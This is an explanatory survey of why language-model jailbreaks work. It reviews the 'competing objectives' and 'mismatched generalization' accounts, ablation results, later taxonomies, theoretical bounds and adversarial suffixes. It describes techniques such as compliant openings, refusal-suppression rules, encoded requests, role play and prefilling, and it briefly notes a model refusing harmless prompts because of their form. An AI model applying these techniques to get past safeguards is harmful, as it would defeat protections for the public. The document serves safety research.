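# Proposed third causes of jailbreaks beyond competing objectives and mismatched generalization

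## The two original explanations of why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. Typically, a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, such as help with a crime, and the chatbot declines. The user then disguises the request or surrounds it with other instructions, and the chatbot answers. People began sharing jailbreaks online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have trained their models against them ever since.

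That training has partly worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many leading models now resist most of the older methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. Protection also differs widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July 2026. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found hundreds of attacks that worked across a whole category of dangerous requests, but it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, a US government watchdog reported that four popular chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after initially refusing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

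The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt brings two things the model learned to do into conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when the model is capable of handling a prompt but its safety training does not generalize to it. Other researchers have since proposed further causes. Whether these are separate from the original two depends a good deal on what the 2023 paper claimed and how well its experiments supported it.

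### How a chat model is made

To process text, a language model first needs software to split it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, the system picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Each token the model writes therefore affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so an answer tends to continue the way it began.

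The first stage of training is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. They adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

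Instruction tuning turns a next-token predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers continue training it with the same objective on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

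Safety training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which developers add harmful questions paired with refusals to the training examples. Large companies do more. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes filtering the pretraining data and collecting adversarial prompts from human testers and other models. Google then applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model of human preferences and from a "critic" model that grades responses against written rules.

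These stages overlap in practice, but nearly all of the model's abilities come from pretraining. Developers later use far less data to train the model to refuse requests that it already has the ability to fulfill.

### KL divergence, activations and attack success rates

Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from where it started, sometimes at the cost of fluent or sensible output. Developers therefore commonly penalize the distance travelled, and they measure that distance with KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is

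D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x.

Suppose a model can either refuse or comply with a harmful request, and that the base model refuses 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 90% of the time. The divergence of the safety-trained model from the base model is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If training had raised the refusal rate only to 20%, the divergence would be about 0.04, and if training had changed nothing, it would be zero. Swapping the two models generally gives a different number, so divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Researchers can also compute it separately for each token position in an answer, and the argument about shallow safety training relies on this kind of comparison.

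Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs. At each layer, the network represents each token as a long vector of activations, often with thousands of entries. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. A direction is a line through this space of vectors, and an activation's position along it can track some property of the text. In a two-dimensional example, the activation (2, 1) has position 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If harmful requests reliably score high on some direction and harmless ones score low, a researcher can use the score to check whether the network has detected the harm, even when its answer gives no sign of it.

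The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under a given attack, is easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it depends on which requests are chosen, how answers are judged, and how many tries the attacker gets. They re-examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first figure counted a request as answered if the most promising of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second was based on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two figures measure different things.

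Errors by the judge can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each actually fail on half of all requests. A judge that is 80% accurate on each can still report failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second. The most informative comparisons for identifying causes therefore come from within a single study that keeps the requests and the judge the same and changes one feature of the attack at a time.

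### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues observe that developers train a chat model for language modelling, instruction following and safety at the same time. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for a prompt on which they conflict, so that the model must produce either the forbidden content or a response that its other training heavily penalizes.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* illustrates competing objectives mainly with an attack that tells the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. The paper suggests that this works in two steps. First, the model writes the phrase because the instruction to do so is harmless, and training discourages refusing harmless instructions. Second, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow that phrase in ordinary text, so the pretraining objective favours answering, and the model continues with the harmful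 content.

A second attack relies more on instruction following. It tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. This lowers the probability of the tokens that begin a refusal, so the answer starts some other way, and pretraining then favours continuing it over abruptly reversing. The paper explains the role-play prompts then circulating online in the same way, since they combined dense instructions about a character with a prescribed opening for each reply.

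Behind the examples is an argument about the training objective itself. Wei and colleagues point to the published recipe for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. Schematically, that recipe maximizes

reward − β · D(new model ‖ earlier model) + γ · (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. A model that became perfectly safe by moving far from its earlier behaviour would pay for it in the second and third terms. Some trade-off between safety and pretraining is therefore present even during safety training, and the authors conclude that a larger model trained on the same objective would inherit it. To remove it, they suggest, developers might have to bring human values in from pretraining onwards.

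This part of the case is inferred from a formula. The formula shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is for a given request or whether it causes a particular jailbreak to succeed.

### Mismatched generalization

The second cause is that pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training, so the model gains abilities that safety training never addressed. Wei and colleagues define mismatched generalization as the case where a prompt falls outside the distribution of the safety data but within the scope of pretraining. The model can follow such a prompt, but what it learned about refusing does not apply.

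Their example is a request written in a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A large model learns the encoding during pretraining because it is common on the internet. Safety data probably contains few or no harmful requests in that form, so the model has had little chance to learn to refuse them. The same reasoning applies to ciphers, translation into other languages, sensitive words split into pieces, unusual output formats, and harmful requests buried among irrelevant ones.

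The companies' own accounts make the premise about coverage plausible. Google says in the *Gemini 2.5* report that it strives for coverage of its safety policies "across common model use cases", and encoded requests are not a common use case. But the authors had no access to the safety data for the 2023 models and could only suppose what was missing from it.

Under competing objectives, a prompt triggers the model's disposition to refuse but a stronger objective overrides it, whereas under mismatched generalization the prompt never triggers that disposition. Many real attacks combine the two, as the strongest ones in the study did.

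### What the experiments found

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They ran 30 methods, including a control that submitted each request unchanged. The main test set of 32 requests combined all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report with 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which came from earlier attempts to elicit harmful responses from the company's own models. The developers considered these requests harmful and had used them to inform their safety training.

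The authors also checked the best attacks on a larger set of 317 requests. GPT-4 generated the requests, and the authors kept only those that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it.

*Jailbroken* sorts about 5,500 hand-labelled responses into three classes. The first is refusals to engage with the harmful content, the second is responses that are both harmful and on topic, and the third, "unclear", is everything else. The third class helped separate models that would not answer from models that could not understand. The answers were not graded for accuracy, so a success here means that the refusal failed, and is only weak evidence of how much real help the attacker got.

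The comparisons relevant to the two causes are the ablations, which change one ingredient of an attack and keep the rest. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (control) | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Compliant opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral greeting as opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules that suppress refusal | 25% | 16% | 28% |
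| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request, encoded answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Strongest combined attack on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% | 3% |

The evidence for competing objectives is fairly good. On GPT-4, prescribing a compliant opening worked on seven of the 32 requests (22%), while prescribing a neutral greeting worked on two (6%), so the content of the opening matters. These counts are small, however. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a standard exact test shows that a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in seven. The result is more convincing with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the counts were nine and one. Claude v1.3 resisted both versions, so its results neither support nor weaken the explanation. The rules that suppress refusal give a clearer contrast. On GPT-4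 they worked on eight of the 32 requests, and on none when inverted, and the other two models show the same pattern.

The ablations show that pushing the model away from its usual refusals makes it answer more often. Both a conflict between objectives and the shallow safety training proposal predict this result, so the ablations cannot identify the mechanism.

Encoding the request raised the success rate on GPT-4 only from 3% to 9%, and did nothing on Claude v1.3. The attack became strong when the model also had to answer in the encoding. If the only problem were that encoded requests lie outside the safety data, encoding the request should account for most of the attack's success. Wei and colleagues remark that the model's partly decoded answer seems to guide whether it refuses, a property that the compliant opening also exploits. Their leading example of mismatched generalization therefore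 appears to work partly because of how an answer unfolds once it has begun.

Combined attacks were by far the most effective. The strongest on GPT-4 used techniques that exploit both causes and succeeded on 94% of the curated requests and 93% of the held-out ones. On each of the three models, at least one of 28 methods worked for every curated request (two of the 30 methods were excluded from this count). This result shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, so it isn't comparable to the success rate of any single attack.

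Claude v1.3 also shows some effects of training against known attacks. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and the role-play prompts that worked on GPT-4 had little or no success on it. One of them had a 75% success rate on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude, though other methods still worked on Claude. Under some of the role-play prompts, Claude also refused to answer a harmless question about a mythical animal, which suggests that it had learned to refuse based on the form of the prompt as much as the harm in it.

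### Larger models and new weaknesses

Encoded requests also provided the paper's clearest evidence that a more capable model can have a weakness that a less capable one lacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, answered 3% of them, and 91% of its responses were unclear. It also failed on a harmless question in the same encoding, so it probably could not read the text. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of the harmful requests.

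Other attacks worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate of the popular role-play prompt fell from 97% to 75%, and that of another prompt fell from 66% to zero. Wei and colleagues therefore claim only that scale can shift the attack surface, not that larger models are easier to break. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend, particularly as they may have differed in safety training as well as size. GPT-4 refused the other 66% of the encoded requests, so its safety training did carry over to the encoding, though less reliably than its ability to read it.

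"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that more data and larger models alone will not fix either failure. Competing objectives come from what the training optimizes, and mismatched generalization may get worse with scale because safety training must cover each new ability. The paper concludes that developers may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag its content.

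All of these figures describe models that have since been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives shutdown dates for the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (September 2024) and GPT-4 (March 2026), and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude v1.3 as retired in November 2024. Outsiders can no longer rerun the tests through those companies, and the success rates don't measure how current systems would perform.

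### What the 2023 study left open

Wei and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers still use its two categories, which have outlasted the models it tested. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that a large literature has since targeted both.

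Later definitions are a little looser. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes competing objectives as a conflict between being helpful and being safe. This omits the pretraining objective of producing a likely continuation, which is half of the original explanation of why a compliant opening works. Whether a later proposal counts as a new cause can therefore depend on which definition is used.

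Wei and colleagues also deliberately limited their study to attackers who reach the model through a chat window, cannot see its weights or training data, and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or rewrite earlier messages. They tested one hostile system prompt on the OpenAI models, and it worked on 53% of requests with GPT-4, but they noted that it fell outside these limits. The study excluded attacks that change the weights. They distinguished jailbreaks from the adversarial examples of older research, which are inputs altered so that a network makes a mistake. Jailbreaks, they said, aim to bring out unsafe abilities rather than errors, and people can usually read and understand them.

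Because the models were proprietary, they acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. They could see which prompts worked, but had to infer what inside the model made them work. They called for open replications of safety-trained models, and asked whether researchers could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically, whether access to the weights would yield stronger attacks, and how well attacks over several rounds of conversation would work.

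*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* presents the two causes as hypotheses, uses them as principles for designing attacks, and calls the work "an early exploration". The success of those attacks is a reason to take both causes seriously, but the paper never argues that every jailbreak must come from one or the other.

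## The case that two causes are enough, and what a third would have to show

One can argue that the two causes must cover every jailbreak, though Wei and colleagues never did. A jailbreak either triggers the model's disposition to refuse or does not. If it does not, safety training has failed to generalize to the prompt, which is mismatched generalization. If it does and the model answers anyway, some other tendency has outweighed refusal, which is competing objectives. Any new cause should therefore be a special case of one of these two.

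The two categories are also useful to people who build defences. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* lists 19 earlier jailbreak detection methods and records which types of attack each one handles. Nine handle both types, nine handle only competing objectives, and one handles only mismatched generalization. If these entries are right, the categories mark a real difference, since a detector can catch one type of attack and miss the other.

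### Broad and narrow readings

The argument that two causes are enough depends on defining both broadly. Mismatched generalization then covers any successful attack whose input differs from the safety data, and competing objectives covers any in which another trained tendency outweighs refusal. Almost every jailbreak fits both definitions. Safety data is finite, so a successful prompt always differs from it in some way, and a model that answers must have had a stronger tendency to answer than to refuse. Under these definitions, the only evidence for either cause is that the attack succeeded.

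On a narrow reading, attributing an attack to either cause requires evidence independent of the attack's success. For mismatched generalization, the safety data should lack inputs like those in the attack, the model should be able to follow them, and its disposition to refuse should stay inactive. Training the model to refuse such inputs should then largely stop the attack from working. For competing objectives, a researcher should be able to name the rival objective and show that strengthening or weakening it changes how often the model answers. These tests can show that a category does not apply to a particular attack, and some attacks may fit neither.

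No result could count against the broad reading. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers asked four models to attack a computer system, described the work as authorized security testing, and used no jailbreak. None of the models refused in 400 trials, which the paper calls consistent with the two failure modes. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for one of the models, but an audit traced those apparent refusals to server failures. Even if that rate had been real, it would seem to be consistent with the two failure modes too.

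*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both mismatched generalization and competing objectives to explain one experiment. After a model was trained to refuse three kinds of unfinished harmful prompt, most other kinds became more effective at jailbreaking it. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns instead of the underlying harm. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with unfinished ones, which the paper attributes to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing a text coherently. But each explanation could easily fit the other result. Complete prompts probably look more like ordinary safety data, and some kinds of unfinished text may give the model a stronger tendency to continue coherently.

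A similar problem affects *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, which combined several known techniques against an open OpenAI model. One technique alone worked in one of seven categories of harm, while the full combination worked in five. The paper presents this as evidence for mismatched generalization, because the model had learned to handle the techniques separately but not together. It also says the combination overloads the reasoning the model uses to judge safety. Such an overload could occur even if the training had included combinations. Pairs of techniques worked in two, three or five categories, and adding a third technique to the best pair did not raise the number. If distance from the safety data were the whole explanation, three techniques should probably work in more categories than two, though seven categories are too few to settle it.

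If coverage were the only aim, one cause would be better than two. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking in general as a "failure of invariance", in which the harmful intent stays the same but a change in the surface of the prompt changes the answer. This description suggests training the model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the direct one. But it doesn't explain why one disguise works and another fails, which a useful account of causes has to do.

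### One attack explained both ways

The encoded requests in the 2023 study show how easily an attack can move between the categories. If the separate effects of encoding the request and encoding the answer added up, doing both would have worked on about 12% of requests with GPT-4. It actually worked on 34%, so most of the attack's success came from combining the two.

Mismatched generalization can explain why a harmful request that is encoded and also asks for an encoded answer may succeed more often than one with only one of those features. Safety data may contain a few encoded requests, and perhaps a few requests for encoded answers, but a harmful request with both features is further from anything the model learned to refuse.

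Competing objectives can also explain why the model answers in the encoding instead of refusing. The instruction to answer that way is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. Once the model has begun an encoded string, pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal in plain English. Wei and colleagues' remark about the partly decoded answer comes close to this account, but they use the compliant opening to illustrate competing objectives and the encoded request to illustrate mismatched generalization.

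The narrow readings could be tested in two ways. Researchers could keep the encoded request the same and prefill the encoded answer, once with the start of a refusal and once with the start of compliance. If the opening decided the outcome, whether safety training covered the request would matter less than Wei and colleagues supposed. Researchers could also train the model to give plain-English refusals to encoded requests, then see whether it still complied when told to answer in the encoding. If the attack stopped working, missing safety-training coverage would be the better explanation. The 2023 ablations include neither comparison.

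This question still matters because attackers still rely on the combination. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers of deployed systems, and 19 of them use ciphers to disguise both inputs and outputs.

### Techniques and causes

Many classifications of jailbreaks have more than two categories, but more categories don't necessarily mean more causes. A technique is what the attacker does to the prompt, whereas a cause is whatever in the model or its training makes the technique work. A technique can exploit more than one cause and can share a cause with other techniques.

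*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning (here meaning manipulation of the conversation, not of the training data). It equates obfuscation with mismatched generalization and goal conflict with competing objectives. The other five families partly divide up these same two causes by the form of the prompt. For example, impersonation includes role play, which Wei and colleagues explained by competing objectives, and cognitive overload includes burying a request among irrelevant ones, which they explained by mismatched generalization.

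Giarrusso and colleagues also had 48 students attack an Italian language model, and labelled the 1,364 conversations. Data poisoning succeeded in 17.2% of the conversations that used it, goal conflict in 11.9% and obfuscation in 9.4%. These figures are weak evidence about causes, because the students chose their own techniques and most conversations combined several.

MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls its classification "mechanism-first" because it groups attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model's behaviour. Each attack receives exactly one label, which makes results easier to reproduce but leaves no way to record that an attack has two causes. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, applied the scheme to eight open-weight models. Unsafe responses rose from 11% without an attack to 19% with one, but three of the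 larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The paper lists several possible reasons, including that the models were robust, that they failed to understand the altered prompts, that the automated judge made errors, and that the models refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks. Success rates for each technique are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, also complain that earlier surveys describe how attacks work but rarely why. They propose four vulnerabilities. Two come from training (unusual inputs and learned patterns of human behaviour), and two from the way models generate text (attention spread too thinly, and dependence on how the answer begins). They then label 43 attacks and match each vulnerability with suitable defences. This is closer to a theory of causes, but they assigned the labels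 by applying definitions by hand and ran no experiments to separate one vulnerability from another. They label one well-known cipher attack with unusual inputs and thinly spread attention, but not with dependence on how the answer begins, even though Wei and colleagues noticed that factor in their own encoded attack.

### The statistical argument

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) addresses why attackers can still get harmful output from a model after safety training. It divides each prompt into a concept, the information requested, and a query, the wording around it, and lets the attacker change only the query. The paper argues that a model that fits its pretraining text well will reproduce harmful material found there, and that preference training makes this material less likely without removing it.

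They blame the KL term in the training objective. When training maximizes reward − β · D(new model ‖ earlier model), the best possible model satisfies

new probability of an answer ∝ earlier probability × exp(reward / β).

If the earlier model complied with a harmful request half the time, and refusing earns 10β more reward than complying, the trained model will refuse about 22,000 times for every time it complies. A larger difference in reward would make compliance rarer, but no finite difference would bring it to zero.

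To turn this into a theorem about jailbreaks, Su and colleagues treat the model's output as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of n possible answers. The point enters a harmful zone when the harmful answers together reach some threshold probability. They assume that an attacker can move the point towards that zone by a distance of up to ε. The chance that the attacker finds a jailbreak is then at least

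1 − γ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rises with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γ measures how densely training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach. A stronger attacker or a larger stock of harmful answers raises the bound. But if training concentrates the models densely enough, γ becomes so large that the bound falls below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof therefore applies only to models that training has not already made extremely safe, although the paper calls jailbreaking unavoidable.

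Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. Text typical of the bad component makes the model more likely to continue in the same manner. If each sentence raises the log-odds of the bad component by an average of g, the two components reach even odds after about ln[(1 − α)/α] / g sentences. With g = 1, this takes about seven sentences if α is one in a thousand and about fourteen if α is one in a million. In this example, training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed. The result holds unless the bad component is removed entirely, and it assumes that the two components remain distinguishable.

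This work doesn't clearly favour two causes. Its complaint about the KL term restates part of the case for competing objectives. Su and colleagues' point that no hand-made set of safe answers can match the variety of harmful ones resembles the case for mismatched generalization. But their theorem combines the two in a single quantity, the size of the safe zone, and assumes that the attacker can shift the output. An unfamiliar encoding, a compliant opening or a meaningless string could each produce that shift. The argument therefore supports at most one general condition, that harmful output remains available, which every jailbreak needs whatever its cause.

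The repair that Su and colleagues propose fits this interpretation. For harmful prompts, they measure the KL penalty against the earlier model's response to a safer version of the prompt. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another. On the first set, the rate fell for every attack tested, including automated searches and prompts written by people. We would expect this if the repair changed a condition the attacks share, though the modest size of the drop suggests that the KL term is only part of the problem.

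Wolf and colleagues explain more specifically how the prompt works. Their model predicts that longer prompts will be more effective, which neither of the original causes requires. This prediction makes their account more relevant to in-context drift.

### Four tests for a separate cause

A third cause has to explain something that the narrow versions of the first two get wrong. Four kinds of evidence could show this. The results below are hypothetical unless a study is named.

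Suppose researchers train an open model themselves, so they know exactly what its safety data contains. They find that a harmful request from that data succeeds after a small change that adds no instruction and keeps the meaning intact, while thousands of random changes of the same size fail. This would meet the standard for a third cause, because neither unfamiliarity nor a competing instruction distinguishes the changes that work from those that fail. If the random changes worked about as well, the case for a third cause would fail, because unfamiliar input would be enough to explain the result.

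A third cause should predict its own pattern in how attack success changes with scale or context. Mismatched generalization, for instance, predicts that an encoded attack will start to work once a model is capable enough to read the encoding. A proposed cause would pass this test if, for example, success rose with the number of earlier exchanges in which the assistant had complied with harmful requests, but not with the same amount of neutral conversation, even in a model whose safety training included many long conversations. If neutral conversation had the same effect and training on long conversations removed it, long inputs would be another gap in safety training's coverage.

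The shape of a curve is weaker evidence for a new cause than its direction. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attacks that try many variations of a request until one works. It found that success does not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had reported, and that an apparent change in the curve after many attempts could come from the hardest prompts in a test set of only 400. A new curve may therefore reflect the choice of prompts rather than a new cause.

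A proposed third cause can also be tested by which repair stops the attack. It would pass if the attack still worked after training on many refusals of the relevant inputs and after weakening the rival objective, but a repair aimed at the proposed cause stopped it without making the model refuse harmless requests. It would fail if training on a modest number of extra refusals stopped the attack. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) shows that the same repair can have different effects depending on how a model lost refusal, though it concerns models whose weights had changed. Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired models from which that direction had been deleted, partly repaired models altered by reinforcement learning, and did almost nothing for models fine-tuned on examples.

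A third cause might be a mechanism inside the model that suppresses refusal. Suppose an attack weakens the signal to refuse a familiar request, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. The mechanism counts as a third cause if restoring that signal brings refusal back and weakening the model's response to instructions does not, because then neither unfamiliar input nor a competing instruction explains the loss. It does not count if the activations match those produced by an unfamiliar encoding that the safety data omitted. Restoring the signal matters because a signal can accompany refusal without controlling it.

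Of these, the inputs and the repair probably matter most. A proposal that fails on both gives developers nothing to do beyond what the original two causes already suggest.

### Deeper explanations and different questions

A proposal can fail these tests and still be correct, because it may explain one of the original causes at a deeper level. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines shallow safety alignment as training that changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to derive this shallowness from the base model's tendency to continue whatever opening it has. This tendency weakens the training signal at later positions, so each update mostly changes the early tokens. The later probabilities stay close to the base model's, which keeps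 the signal weak in the next update.

If the derivation is right, it explains why the pretraining objective prevails once an answer begins by complying, which Wei and colleagues took as given. It would extend the competing-objectives explanation without adding a third cause. Shallowness would count as a separate cause only if it produced jailbreaks that could not be predicted from a conflict between objectives, or if it could be repaired without removing that conflict.

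Other proposals address different questions. The statistical argument is about why a model can still produce harmful output at all, and classifications of technique describe what attackers do. Proposals about changes to the weights address how a model can lose its tendency to refuse, but a jailbreak in the strict sense is an input to a model whose weights stay fixed.

A proposed third cause can be defined in a way that barely separates it from one of the original two. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds lack of adversarial robustness, which it defines as a weakness in regions of harmful text where the model has seen too few training examples. It defines mismatched generalization by regions that the safety data does not cover. On these definitions, the two differ only in how much data is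 missing, and more examples should fix both. To count as a separate cause, lack of adversarial robustness would have to be defined by something other than a shortage of examples.

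## Adversarial non-robustness as the third cause

Peláez-González and colleagues make the most explicit proposal for a third cause. They accept both of Wei and colleagues' explanations and add a lack of adversarial robustness, meaning that a small change to the input can alter the model's behaviour even when a person would see no reason why it should. Their first definition barely separates it from mismatched generalization, but research on image models suggests a better one. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial suffixes, which are usually meaningless strings that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request.

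### A map of the training data

The proposal begins with a map of the text a model learns from. The largest region is all the pretraining text. The authors imagine scoring each piece of it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. A much smaller region holds the answers developers use to train the model on human preferences. Some are helpful, some harmful, and some both.

On this map, competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions overlap, and mismatched generalization arises in pretraining text that the preference data doesn't cover. Lack of robustness occurs in parts of the harmful region without "sufficient training examples", but the map doesn't show how many would be sufficient.

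Later in the same paper, Peláez-González and colleagues describe the weakness differently, without reconciling the two descriptions. They say training can produce very specific rules that fit the noise and biases in the data, and these rules may make a network respond differently to a slightly altered input. This description is a better candidate for a separate cause, because a network could learn such rules even where it has plenty of examples.

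The attacks they assign to this category don't fit either description well. Their table lists 18 attacks on text models, and 11 of them produce readable text. Some paraphrase the request, while others use a second language model to rewrite it in various styles. A rewritten request could easily include role play or a false justification, which Wei and colleagues would explain by competing objectives. An algorithm generates all 18 attacks, but this shared feature describes the attacker's technique, not the model's weakness.

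In their map, Peláez-González and colleagues also move the compliant opening out of the competing objectives category. They classify prefilling, in which the attacker writes that opening directly, as "output mismatched generalization" because safety data may cover the harmful request but not an answer that has already started to comply.

Their mixed category holds attacks that exploit more than one cause. Of its ten text attacks, eight involve a lack of robustness and two involve all three causes. One of those two combines a suffix found by search with a hand-written prompt. Allowing several causes per attack is more realistic than giving each attack a single label, and it supports their warning that a defence against one weakness can leave the others open. However, they assigned the causes by reading descriptions of the attacks, and in some cases they counted misspelled words alone as a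 robustness attack. They did not test the attacks with one component removed at a time, so the category doesn't show that the robustness component contributed to any attack's success.

### The stronger version from image models

An image classifier's only task is to name what is in a picture. An attacker can often change the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, yet the classifier gives a different answer. This failure involves no competing objective, and the altered picture requires no unfamiliar skill. If language models have the same weakness, it could cause jailbreaks that neither original explanation covers.

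A simple example shows why such changes are easy to find by search but hard to find by chance. Suppose a model scores an image by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If the attacker instead matches each direction to the sign of the weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 2, about 100 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but they too have many inputs whose small effects can add up.

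*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) suggests why training produces these sensitivities. Images contain patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using these "non-robust features", so on this view the weakness comes from successful training rather than from a gap in it. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), non-robust features can account for much, if not all, of the high accuracy that networks reach on standard image datasets.

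The theory also predicts that an attack on one network should often work on another trained on similar data, because the patterns belong to the data and both networks should rely on similar ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* found support for this in image classifiers.

If this applies to jailbreaks, a search could find a change to a familiar request that stops the model from refusing it, even though random changes of the same size fail. More examples of ordinary refusals would not necessarily help.

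The analogy with images is loose in two ways. Text changes by whole tokens rather than by the tiny amounts possible with pixels, and a suffix may be longer than the request it follows. A string that is meaningless to people may also have some meaning for the model. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations with and without searched suffixes, just before the model began its answer. Across several models, the suffixes shifted activations towards concepts including those the researchers had labelled "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that non-robust features in images are also related to meaningful ones.

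### Encoded requests and the division proposed by Pfau

In a short online essay, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Pfau instead divides attacks into cognition attacks and generalization attacks. Cognition attacks exploit the particular circuits inside a model. These circuits are generally useful, but an attacker who can vary many parts of the input may find a way to combine them that produces bad behaviour. Generalization attacks exploit training that never fully specified what the model should do. Pfau's example is a harmful request from a user who claims their life depends on the answer, since ordinary training questions don't determine how a model should respond to that.

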